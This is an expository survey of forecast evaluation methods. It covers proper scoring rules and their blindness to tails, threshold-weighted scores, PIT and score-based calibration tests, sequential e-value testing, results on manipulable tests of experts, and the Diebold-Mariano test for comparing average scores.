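Users often care most about rare, extreme outcomes, but a good average score provides little assurance that a forecast predicts these well. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that this limitation applies to every proper scoring rule, under mild conditions on the expected scores. Whatever the true distribution, a forecast with a much heavier tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

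The proof mixes the true distribution P with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution Q. Call the mixture M. If M were the truth, propriety would give M an expected score at least as good as P's:

(1 − λ)S(M, P) + λS(M, Q) ≤ (1 − λ)S(P, P) + λS(P, Q)

If Q were the truth, propriety would make S(M, Q) at least S(Q, Q). Substituting this and rearranging gives

d(M, P) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · d(P, Q)

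The right side goes to zero as λ does. But for any λ > 0, the tail of M, far enough out, comes almost entirely from Q.

For example, let P be N(0, 1) and let M be a mixture of 99% N(0, 1) and 1% N(0, 100) (standard deviation 10). Values beyond ±10 occur about once in 315 cases under M and practically never under P. If P is true, forecasting M instead of P raises the expected CRPS by only 0.00018, from 0.564, and raises the logarithmic score by at most 0.01 on any outcome.

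The opposite mistake, stating P when the truth is M, is usually more dangerous because the forecast leaves out the extreme cases. The CRPS divergence is symmetric, so the expected penalty is again 0.00018. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to this mistake, with a divergence of about 0.4, because outcomes near 10 have almost no density under P. The choice of score therefore matters for tails, even though no proper score can exclude every kind of tail error.

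Using more scores does not solve the problem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) extend the negative result to collections of proper scores, and they note that it also covers scores weighted towards the tail. They recommend checking calibration in the tail directly. This means checking whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the sizes of the excesses match the forecast distributions.

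Another option is to score a high quantile or an *Expected Shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, instead of the limiting shape of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often want the tail's shape only as a step towards one of these quantities. Proper comparisons exist for both, although Expected Shortfall has to be scored together with the corresponding quantile. These comparisons can still require a lot of data, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning predictions from tables of data, gives the same warning about rare events.

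In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) instead score the ratios of the k largest observations to the (k+1)th largest. For heavy-tailed data, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution that depends only on the *tail index*, which measures how slowly the probability of large values falls. Doubling a high threshold halves the probability of exceeding it when the index is 1, and divides it by four when the index is ½. A proper score on the ratios can separate forecasts with different tail indices, because the (k+1)th largest observation moves further into the tail as the sample grows.

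Their theory assumes independent observations from one common distribution. That may be reasonable for the car insurance claims they analyse, but it doesn't hold for daily forecasts when the true distribution keeps changing. They examine changes of scale only in simulations, where the effect on the results was minor.

### Scoring only the extreme cases

Testing forecasts of extremes only on the cases in which something extreme happened makes a proper scoring rule improper. If rain forecasts are scored only on wet days, for example, the best forecast is always a 100% chance of rain. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem after the position of forecasters, for whom always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

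The simulation draws μ from N(0, 1/3) and then the outcome from N(μ, 2/3). The perfect forecaster sees μ and states the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster states N(0, 1) every time. The "extremist" sees μ but adds 2.5 to the mean. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS over all 10,000 cases and over only the cases with outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%), along with the average of a weighted CRPS that remains proper.

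| Forecast | All cases | Only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, N(μ, 2/3) | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional, N(0, 1) | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist, N(μ + 2.5, 2/3) | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the selected cases. Selecting cases by outcome amounts to multiplying the score by a weight w(y), which is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. Lerch and colleagues explain that the best forecast under such a score has a density proportional to w(y)p(y) instead of the true density p(y). With a cut-off at 1.64, this forecast assigns probability 1 to outcomes above 1.64, which have only a 5% chance of occurring.

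The problem affects current comparisons of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-number forecasts from three AI models and the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to score better when the evaluation used only observed records, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that included all cases. The AI models predicted too few extremes and lost points mostly through misses. The physics-based model lost more through false alarms, which an evaluation restricted to observed records does not count.

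The weighted scores aren't neutral either. If the record is 40 °C, the threshold-weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used gives a penalty of 1 when the forecast is 39 °C and the outcome is 41 °C, but a penalty of 3 when the forecast is 41 °C and the outcome is 39 °C. This asymmetry may encourage more cautious forecasts. The restricted evaluation is weaker evidence than the weighted one because it can favour a forecast that is too extreme, but the weighted result also reflects a judgement about how heavily to penalise false alarms.

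For distributions, the usual remedy is the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes as the most extensively used score of its kind. It puts the weight on the thresholds inside the integral and keeps every case:

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The threshold-weighted CRPS remains proper because each threshold still contributes a Brier score. In the simulation, it restores the correct order of the forecasts. If the weight is zero below a cut-off, the score cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below that cut-off, so it is no longer strictly proper. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) combines it with the ordinary CRPS, which makes the score strictly proper again while keeping the emphasis on extremes.

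Evaluators can also select cases using the forecasts or anything else available before the outcome. The identity for expected scores holds separately on each occasion, so it still holds after this kind of selection. For example, an evaluator could keep only the days on which at least one of two forecasters gave a record more than a 10% chance. This keeps the false alarms but omits the records that neither forecaster considered that likely.

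Weighting isn't always worthwhile. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed rival and found that the ordinary logarithmic score often identified the correct one more reliably than the weighted scores did, especially when the weights covered only the far tail. They explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. When one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio, which is in effect a difference in logarithmic scores. The argument is weaker when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are.

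Evaluators can also weight outcomes without noticing. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the forecaster's average score divided by that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With a single case and a reference forecast of 0.2, the reference's Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing by these scores makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as the same error on a wet day, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% gets the best expected skill score by stating 4%. The incentive to misreport fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, and comparing raw average scores on the same cases avoids it.

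## Can outcomes show that a forecast is correct, and not only better than another?

Comparing average scores shows which of two forecasts is closer to the truth, but not whether either is correct. Evaluators check for correctness with *absolute tests*. They assume that the forecasts are correct, work out something that must then be true of the outcomes, and check whether it is. If the check clearly fails, some of the forecasts were probably wrong, but a pass doesn't show that they were all correct, because they may be wrong in a way that the check can't detect.

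### Turning many forecasts into one sample

The most common check uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative distribution evaluated at the outcome:

Z = F(Y)

Tuesday's forecast was normal with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the reading was 21 °C. The forecast gave a probability of 0.933 to a reading at or below 21 °C, so the PIT is 0.933. Wednesday's forecast has mean 11 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, so a reading of 9.5 °C would have a PIT of 0.309. The two PIT values are on the same scale even though the forecast distributions differ.

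If F is continuous and correct, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

P(Z ≤ z) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(z)) = F(F⁻¹(z)) = z

Because the result is the same for every F, the evaluator can pool a season of differing forecasts, each with one outcome, into a single sample. Comparing that sample with the uniform distribution, which is fully specified, is the classical one-sample problem.

For forecasts one step ahead, the PIT values should also be independent. When the forecaster states Wednesday's distribution, Tuesday's outcome is already known. If the forecast uses that knowledge correctly, Wednesday's PIT is uniform whatever Tuesday's PIT was. Independence can fail at longer horizons, because the forecaster has to state the next forecast before seeing the outcome of the last one. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, note that for forecasts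 q steps ahead, only PIT values at least q steps apart are guaranteed to be independent.

Some forecast distributions have jumps. A rainfall forecast might give no rain a probability of 0.6, so F jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero. On a dry day, the evaluator draws the PIT at random between 0 and 0.6, which keeps it uniform if the forecast is right.

To run the test, the evaluator computes the PIT for every pair of forecast and outcome and applies any test of uniformity, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, add that evaluators usually draw a histogram, since a p-value does not show what is wrong. A histogram that slopes to one side indicates bias. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

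Suppose again that the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is N(0, 4). Only 0.5% of PIT values fall below 0.1, instead of 10%, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. The largest gap between the distribution of the PIT and the uniform distribution is 0.161. The 5% threshold, 1.36/√N, drops below this gap at 72 outcomes, so a few months of daily forecasts should usually be enough to detect the error.

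### Comparing the realised score with the implied one

Even for a correct forecast, the PIT is generally not uniform when the forecast covers several quantities at once. With two independent quantities, F(Y) is the product of two independent uniform numbers, which falls below 0.1 about 33% of the time instead of 10%. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) solve this in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* by first reducing each forecast-outcome pair to a single number, its score under a proper scoring rule.

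The hypothesis they test is *auto-calibration*, which means that the distribution of the outcome, given the forecast F, is F itself. Someone who receives an auto-calibrated forecast and knows nothing else should use it unchanged. Such a forecast also implies what its own average score will be, namely its entropy H(F), and the evaluator can compute this before the outcome is known. The test uses the difference

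D = S(F, Y) − H(F)

If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the mean of D is zero. The *entropy test* of Knüppel and colleagues checks this with a t-test whose standard error allows for dependence between periods. A positive mean shows overconfidence, because the scores were worse than the forecasts implied, and a negative mean shows underconfidence.

The table applies the test to the forecast N(0, 4), whose logarithmic score is 1.612 + y²/8.

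| True distribution | Score implied by the forecast | Expected realised score | Mean of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4) | 2.112 | 2.112 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | 2.112 | 1.737 | −0.375 |
| N(√3, 1) | 2.112 | 2.112 | 0 |

In the second row, the test detects that the forecast is too wide. In the third row, the forecast is too wide and its mean is also 1.73 too low, but the test misses both errors. The score depends on the outcome only through y², whose expected value in the third row is 4, as the forecast implies, so more data would not help. An ordinary PIT test would quickly detect that the mean is too low, since 96% of the PIT values would be above one half.

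Knüppel and colleagues propose a second version, which compares the whole distribution of the scores. For each forecast, the evaluator simulates many values X from F and computes the share that score no worse than the actual outcome. This share is a PIT for the score, so it should be uniform if F is correct. In the third row of the table, it would be below 0.1 in about 5% of cases and above 0.9 in about 6%, instead of 10% each, so a long enough record would reveal the problem. Knüppel and colleagues recommend this version when detecting errors matters most, and the entropy test when the result should be easy to interpret. A plot of D over time can also show when a forecaster was overconfident.

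They illustrate this with a forecast for two correlated quantities whose variances and covariance are half the true values. The implied logarithmic score is then too low by 1 on average, which is obvious in a sample of 1,000. But whether a forecast counts as overconfident can depend on the score. Knüppel and colleagues point out that if the outcome is normal, a t distribution with the correct mean and variance is overconfident on the logarithmic score, but not on a score that depends only on the mean and variance.

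Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, reject requiring the average logarithmic score to match the entropy of the true distribution, which is the best achievable value, because the tester would have to know that entropy in advance. The entropy test instead compares the average score with the entropy of the stated forecast. The tester can calculate this, but a vague forecaster can pass. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who always states N(0, 2) passes because the forecast's entropy and average score are both 1.766, although a forecaster who sees μ achieves a better score of 1.419.

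### Probabilities of events

For yes-or-no events, evaluators traditionally group the forecasts by stated probability, as with the Chicago rain forecasts. When the stated probabilities take many different values, the evaluator has to choose the groups, and the result can depend on that choice. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, avoids grouping by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and adding up the errors Y − q along the way. The test statistic is the largest absolute value that this running sum reaches, divided by the square root of the summed q(1 − q):

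τ = max |Σ (Yₖ − qₖ)| / √(Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ))

The sum in the numerator covers the forecasts at or below a cut-off, and τ uses the maximum over all cut-offs. If the forecasts are calibrated, the running sum behaves like a random walk, and for large samples τ has a known distribution that is the same for every data source. A τ above about 2.24 rejects calibration at the 5% level.

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but are too extreme. Events given a probability of 0.1 happen 22% of the time, events given 0.9 happen 78% of the time, and the frequency rises linearly in between. The average forecast equals the overall frequency, so comparing the averages would not reveal the error. The running sum rises while the forecasts are below 0.5 and falls once they are above it. With 600 forecasts, its expected peak is 22.5 events, which is just enough to reach the threshold.

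Bröcker makes three assumptions to derive the distribution of τ:

- Each stated probability equals the probability of the event given the current forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. This is the hypothesis under test.
- The pairs of forecasts and outcomes are strictly stationary and ergodic.
- Given the data up to two steps earlier, the forecast has a continuous distribution, so no single value has a positive probability of being stated.

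The third assumption excludes forecasters who round to tenths, as the one in Chicago did. The test also requires one-step-ahead forecasts. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains that for such forecasts the calibration hypothesis itself determines how successive errors can depend on each other. At longer horizons the hypothesis constrains this dependence less, and the proof needs a further condition that limits dependence over time.

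The test rejects with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that the last two assumptions hold and the event's probability given the stated forecast q differs from q with positive probability. This guarantee is stronger than most calibration tests offer because it covers miscalibration of any shape. Regression-based tests, for example, check only whether a straight-line adjustment would improve the forecasts. But the guarantee doesn't cover everything in the first assumption. A forecaster who ignores yesterday's outcome can pass if the stated probabilities are right on average for each value of q.

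The same method works for a stated quantile, and in this case nothing has to be estimated. For each of the n outcomes, the evaluator records 1 if the outcome is at or below the stated quantile at level α and 0 otherwise, then subtracts α. The evaluator adds up the results and divides by √(nα(1 − α)). A forecast distribution can be checked this way one quantile at a time.

### Testing while the forecasts come in

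Most of these tests require the evaluator to fix the number of forecasts in advance. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. Testing at that point is invalid, because the forecaster chose to stop based on the data. Waiting may be worse, because if the bias changes direction in the second half of the year, the PIT values for the whole year can look uniform.

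Their solution uses *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, like the payout from a fair bet of 1. If the hypothesis is that the PIT is uniform, any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 gives an e-value when evaluated at the PIT value. The density 2z, for example, is a bet that the PIT values will tend to be high. It pays 2 × 0.933 = 1.87 on Tuesday and 2 × 0.309 = 0.62 on Wednesday. Someone who starts with 1 and reinvests everything has 1.15 after two days.

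If the one-step forecasts are calibrated, the probability that this capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the capital every day, reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20, and still have a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This holds however the true distributions change over time, as long as each forecast remains calibrated given the earlier PIT values.

The tester has to choose each bet before the PIT value is known. Arnold and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the earlier PIT values and use its density as the next bet, so each bet reflects the errors so far. Beta densities can slope up or down, or form a U or a hump, which covers the usual problems. In their simulations, the method detected errors about as well as tests with a fixed sample size.

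For forecasts h steps ahead, the method runs h separate sequences of bets, each using every h-th forecast, and averages the results. Monitoring the average continuously requires a higher threshold. For forecasts three days ahead, the average of the highest capital each sequence has reached so far must be about 60 instead of 20.

### Wrong forecasts that pass

The best-known counterexample to PIT tests is the "unfocused" forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues. The true distribution is again N(μ, 1), and the forecaster sees μ. Each time, the forecaster tosses a coin to set τ to 1 or −1, then forecasts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1). Every forecast is wrong, because its mean is half a unit too high or too low and its spread is too large.

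The PIT is nevertheless exactly uniform. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution of N(0, 1). When τ = 1, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below μ + x is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]. Choose x so that this equals p. The PIT is then at most p when the outcome is at most μ + x, which has probability Φ(x). When τ = −1, the forecast reaches the same value p one unit lower, at μ + x − 1, and the outcome is below that point with probability Φ(x − 1). The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so

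P(Z ≤ p) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p

The score-based tests don't help here. The mixture is symmetric about its centre, and reflecting it swaps the true and false components. The logarithmic score therefore has the same distribution whichever component the outcome comes from, so the realised scores follow the distribution that the forecast implies.

Gneiting and colleagues also discuss meteorologist Thomas Hamill's example of a forecaster who picks at random among N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) and N(μ, 1.69). The distribution of this forecaster's PIT is never more than 0.0032 away from uniform. The 5% threshold of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test falls to that size only after about 180,000 outcomes, or nearly 500 years of daily forecasts.

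Checking that the PIT values are independent doesn't solve the problem either. Arnold and colleagues construct an unfocused forecaster for a series in which each value equals the previous one plus standard normal noise. Its PIT values are both uniform and independent, yet its forecasts are not auto-calibrated. They cite a result that uniform and independent PIT values guarantee auto-calibration for one-step forecasts based only on past outcomes, but most forecasters also use other information, such as satellite images or expert judgement.

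An auto-calibrated forecast can be less accurate than one that is not auto-calibrated. The forecaster who always states N(0, 2) is auto-calibrated but has an expected logarithmic score of 1.766, which is worse than the unfocused forecaster's 1.530. A user who required auto-calibration before comparing scores would choose the less accurate forecaster.

Rain forecasts give a simpler example of the same point. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster states 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones, while another always states 50%. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half the days given a 50% chance. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the Brier score into two parts to show the difference. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days when it was stated. The *refinement score* is the average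 variance of the outcomes among days with the same stated probability. The table adds a third forecaster, who states 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third forecaster fails a calibration test but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and has a much better Brier score than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show that miscalibration is easy to repair. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather. No such adjustment can help the forecaster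 who always says 50% to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Testing calibration only on days that follow a wet day would expose that forecaster, because it never rains on those days although the stated probability is 50%. But the evaluator has to think of selecting those days. Foster and Vohra describe a pattern of two dry days followed by two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, and over odd and even days separately. It fails on days that follow two dry days in a row, which are always wet. Any finite list of such checks leaves some patterns undetected.

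### Using other forecasts as a check

Rival forecasts can provide further checks. Strähl and Ziegel call a forecaster *cross-calibrated* with respect to a group of forecasters if the PIT is uniform given all their forecasts and the past outcomes. A forecaster who always states N(0, 2) passes the ordinary PIT test but fails this one if a rival states N(μ, 1), because the rival's forecast reveals μ and the PIT is not uniform given μ.

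To test cross-calibration at a level z, such as 0.1, Strähl and Ziegel record whether each PIT value is at or below z. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts this from the z-quantiles of the forecasts in the group. If the forecast is cross-calibrated, the probability is z on every occasion and the rivals' quantiles have no predictive value. Repeating the test at many levels, with a correction for the number of tests, also shows which part of the forecast distribution is wrong, such as only the high values.

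The group must include the forecaster under test. Otherwise the unfocused forecaster passes again, even if the group contains the perfect forecaster, because knowing μ doesn't reveal the coin toss and the errors still cancel. Including the unfocused forecast makes the errors detectable, because the two forecasts together reveal the result of the toss. When τ = 1, the outcome is above the unfocused forecast's median only 31% of the time.

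The unfocused forecast's problem can be detected even without a rival forecast. When its centre is above zero, the coin is more likely to have pushed it up than down, and 57% of outcomes fall below its median. About 180 such days would be enough to detect the difference from 50% statistically. This checks auto-calibration, which Strähl and Ziegel show is a special case of cross-calibration.

A forecast in a group is cross-calibrated if it is the correct distribution given the group's forecasts and the past outcomes. Its expected score is then at least as good as the others' under every strictly proper scoring rule. Cross-calibration is probably the most useful absolute test, because it rules out mistakes that the available rivals could have corrected. But it depends on who the rivals are, and it does not cover information that none of them used.

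The test also assumes that later information adds nothing to what the forecasters already knew about an outcome. This assumption looks doubtful for weather models, because Wednesday's run starts from observations that may include Tuesday's temperature.

### Passing without any knowledge

The unfocused forecaster knows μ, but a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass a PIT test. Suppose a forecaster draws a random number u between 0 and 1 every evening, then gives probability u to temperatures below −100 °C and probability 1 − u to temperatures above 100 °C. Any plausible thermometer reading has a PIT of exactly u, so the PIT values are uniform and independent, although every forecast is absurd. A proper score would reveal the problem immediately. The logarithmic score, for example, is infinite every day.

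Faking calibration is harder for yes-or-no events, but still possible. An opponent, usually called Nature, can defeat a forecaster who follows a fixed rule if it knows the rule and makes it rain exactly when the stated probability is below one half. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can avoid this defeat by randomising. On every possible sequence of weather, their method's calibration score becomes arbitrarily small with probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds even if Nature knows the method and all earlier forecasts, as long as it does not know the next random draw.

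The proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey treats this as a game between the forecaster and Nature. A forecaster who knew Nature's plan, including the probabilities in it, could state the true probability each day, rounded to a grid such as tenths, and would be nearly calibrated. The *minimax theorem* of game theory implies that in a game like this, the forecaster can do equally well by choosing a randomised strategy first, without knowing Nature's plan, so there is a single strategy that is nearly calibrated whatever the plan.

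This can be done in a practical amount of time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the calibration error of known methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T periods, so quadrupling the number of periods halves the error. They also prove that no method can do better in general against this kind of opponent.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to tests in general. The theorem has two conditions:

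- The test gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods, using only the stated forecasts and the outcomes.
- Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who states its true conditional probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

A randomised strategy then exists that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. With ε = 0.05, the ignorant forecaster passes at least 95% of the time, the same guarantee a real expert has. The forecaster has to know the test, but Foster and Vohra argue that keeping it secret doesn't help, because a secret test amounts to a random choice among possible tests, and this mixture also satisfies the conditions.

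The second condition makes the test vulnerable. If Nature chose at random between several processes, the result would be another process, and a forecaster who knew the odds could state its probabilities and would have to pass. So however Nature chooses, there is a forecast that the test must pass.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example of how such a strategy can work. The test accepts a forecaster who gave the observed sequence a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero and gives each of the others 1/1,023. The forecaster then fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a probability of about 0.1% whatever process generates the outcomes.

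Requiring a larger margin, for example a probability at least 20 times the benchmark's, prevents cheating but violates the second condition. If the coin is fair, no strategy can reach that margin more than 5% of the time. But an expert who correctly says that the coin is fair has a ratio of exactly 1 and so always fails.

Later work examined whether a more demanding inspector could avoid the theorem's conclusion. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) describes the main extension by Olszewski and Sandroni and adds another. The table shows what each kind of test may use. Every test in it must accept the true process with high probability, whatever that process is.

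| Kind of test | What it may use | Can an ignorant forecaster pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Stated forecasts and outcomes up to the deadline | Yes |
| No deadline, but any rejection comes at a finite date | Outcomes so far, and what the forecaster would have said after other outcomes up to that date | Yes |
| Infinite record of one-period forecasts | All stated forecasts and outcomes, combined by any *Borel* rule | Yes |
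| Whole future stated at the start | A probability for every event, including events that only an infinite sequence decides | Not always |

The Borel condition has no practical importance, because it excludes only rules so irregular that constructing them requires the axiom of choice. For the last row, *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that accepts the truth and that no randomised strategy can be sure of passing. The forecaster must supply a complete probability distribution over the infinite future, which hardly any real forecaster could do. Foster and Vohra add that even tests that reject an ignorant forecaster in finite time may take an extremely long time to do so.

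These theorems prove that a strategy exists, but finding it can be difficult. Foster and Vohra describe a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently. The danger also depends on incentives. A weather service that fits a model to past data isn't choosing its forecasts to pass a PIT test, so the unfocused forecaster is a more realistic concern there. A consultant or fund manager who is paid for passing has a reason to look for such strategies.

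### Ruling out some processes, or adding a second expert

The impossibility results assume that a test must be fair to experts on every conceivable process, which statisticians rarely require. Pomatto assumes instead that the process belongs to a known set, called a *paradigm*, and that the test rejects any forecast outside it. The paradigm is *testable* if, for any ε > 0, some test that ends in finite time meets two requirements. First, an expert who states the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Second, for every strategy an ignorant forecaster might use, there is a process in the paradigm under which that strategy passes with probability at most ε.

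The paradigm is testable exactly when an outside observer who is uncertain about the process could make forecasts very different from those of each individual process in the paradigm. The test then compares the expert with this observer, and the expert passes by giving the observed sequence a higher probability, which is the same as having a better total logarithmic score.

For example, suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, which the expert must name at the start. The observer initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates after each toss. Over 100 tosses, the observer gives each possible number of heads a probability of 1/101. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are 30 heads, an expert who said 0.3 gave the observed sequence about 8.8 times the observer's probability and passes. An expert who said 0.5 gave it about 0.002 times the observer's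 probability and fails.

An expert who knows the true value passes about 96% of the time in this example. A random guess has about a 19% chance of passing after those 100 tosses, and about a 3% chance after 10,000 tosses with the same share of heads. A forecaster can no longer use the strategy of excluding one sequence, because the resulting forecast doesn't correspond to any coin with a fixed probability.

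Pomatto's condition also shows that stationarity alone doesn't make a paradigm testable. An observer's average over stationary processes is itself stationary, so an ignorant forecaster could state it without leaving the paradigm. The paradigm of processes that are both stationary and ergodic is testable, although the record may have to be very long. A coin whose probability of heads is drawn once and then kept forever is stationary but not ergodic, because its long-run frequency of heads varies from one run to another. The observer's forecasts above are of this kind, and they differ from those of every ergodic process once the record is long enough.

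*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a different restriction, allowing only theories that a forecaster can learn from data and whose predictions about the distant future eventually stop changing as new data arrive. The expert names a date by which the learning will be complete, and the test then checks a sharp prediction of later frequencies. Informed experts pass, and uninformed ones can't manipulate the result. Both approaches rely partly on an assumption about the process rather than on data, since they would reject an expert on a process outside the chosen set.

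A tester could also accept a test that unfairly rejects some experts. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test in which the tester starts with her own beliefs about the process and compares the expert's likelihood with her own. The test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability under those beliefs. It rejects informed experts when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself. This seems a minor drawback for someone hiring an expert, because the expert would have added little.

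The remaining reply is to test two experts against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, assume that one of the two knows the true distribution, but they assume nothing else about the process. Their test tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two experts gave to the observed outcomes. Within a fixed number of periods, it identifies the informed expert with any desired reliability, unless the two have made nearly the same forecasts. It uses only the forecasts they made. The uninformed expert can no longer avoid detection by using a mixture of possible processes, because the rival's forecasts are based on the true process.

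This protection disappears if neither expert knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters, working independently, can pass a test meant to identify an expert who knows the true process, however the data turn out. The winner of a comparison may therefore be wrong too, and a better score is evidence only that its forecasts were closer to the truth than the loser's.

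## How is a difference in average scores tested?

A gap between two average scores may be due to chance. The usual way to check is the Diebold-Mariano test, from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Diebold and Mariano had single-number forecasts in mind, but the test needs only a series of score differences, so it works equally well for forecast distributions.

### From score differences to a test statistic

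The test has five steps:

1. For each outcome, subtract one forecast's score from the other's: dᵢ = S(Fᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Gᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Average the n differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate the *long-run variance*, ω² = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + …], where γ(0) is the variance of the differences and γ(k) is the covariance between differences k periods apart.
4. Divide the average by its estimated standard deviation: DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n).
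5. Compare the result with a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The null hypothesis is that E(dᵢ) = 0 for every i. Under a proper scoring rule, this means that the two forecasts have the same expected divergence from the true distribution. The forecasts can differ, and both can be wrong. For example, if the true distribution is N(0, 1), the null hypothesis holds for the forecasts N(½, 1) and N(−½, 1).

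By the central limit theorem, the average of many score differences is approximately normal even if the individual differences aren't, as long as the dependence between them fades quickly enough and the series is sufficiently stable. Diebold and Mariano also allow forecast errors to be correlated over time and between the two forecasters.

Suppose again that the truth is N(0, 1), and that one forecaster correctly states N(0, 1) while another states N(0, 4). For an observation y, the second forecaster's logarithmic score minus the first's is 0.693 − 0.375y², which has mean 0.318 and standard deviation 0.530. With 50 independent cases, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.530/√50 = 0.075, so a typical value of the statistic is 0.318/0.075 = 4.2, well above 1.96.

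Scoring both forecasters on the same outcomes reduces the variance of the difference between their scores, because an unusual outcome moves both scores in the same direction and part of this shared movement cancels. If each forecaster had faced a separate set of 50 outcomes, the two variances would add and the statistic would be only about 3.1.

Autocorrelation can weaken the evidence considerably. Large values of |y| might come in runs, for instance, because unsettled weather lasts several days. N(0, 1) is then correct only for a forecaster who doesn't know the recent outcomes. Suppose the score differences follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, so that their correlation is 0.5 one day apart, 0.25 two days apart and so on. The long-run variance is then three times γ(0), and the statistic falls from 4.2 to about 2.4. The 50 cases contain about as much information as 17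 independent ones. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, a 2026 paper, describes positive autocorrelation as typical of macroeconomic studies.

The formula for the standard deviation needs some care, because the 2019 preprint by Ziel and Berk misprints it. They give the standard deviation of the average difference as √γ(0), which is the standard deviation of a single difference. The correct expression is

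√( [γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k)] / n ), with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1.

For large n this is approximately √(ω²/n), and without autocorrelation it is √(γ(0)/n). With the misprinted formula, the statistic in the example would stay near 0.6 no matter how many cases the evaluator collected.

### Overlapping horizons

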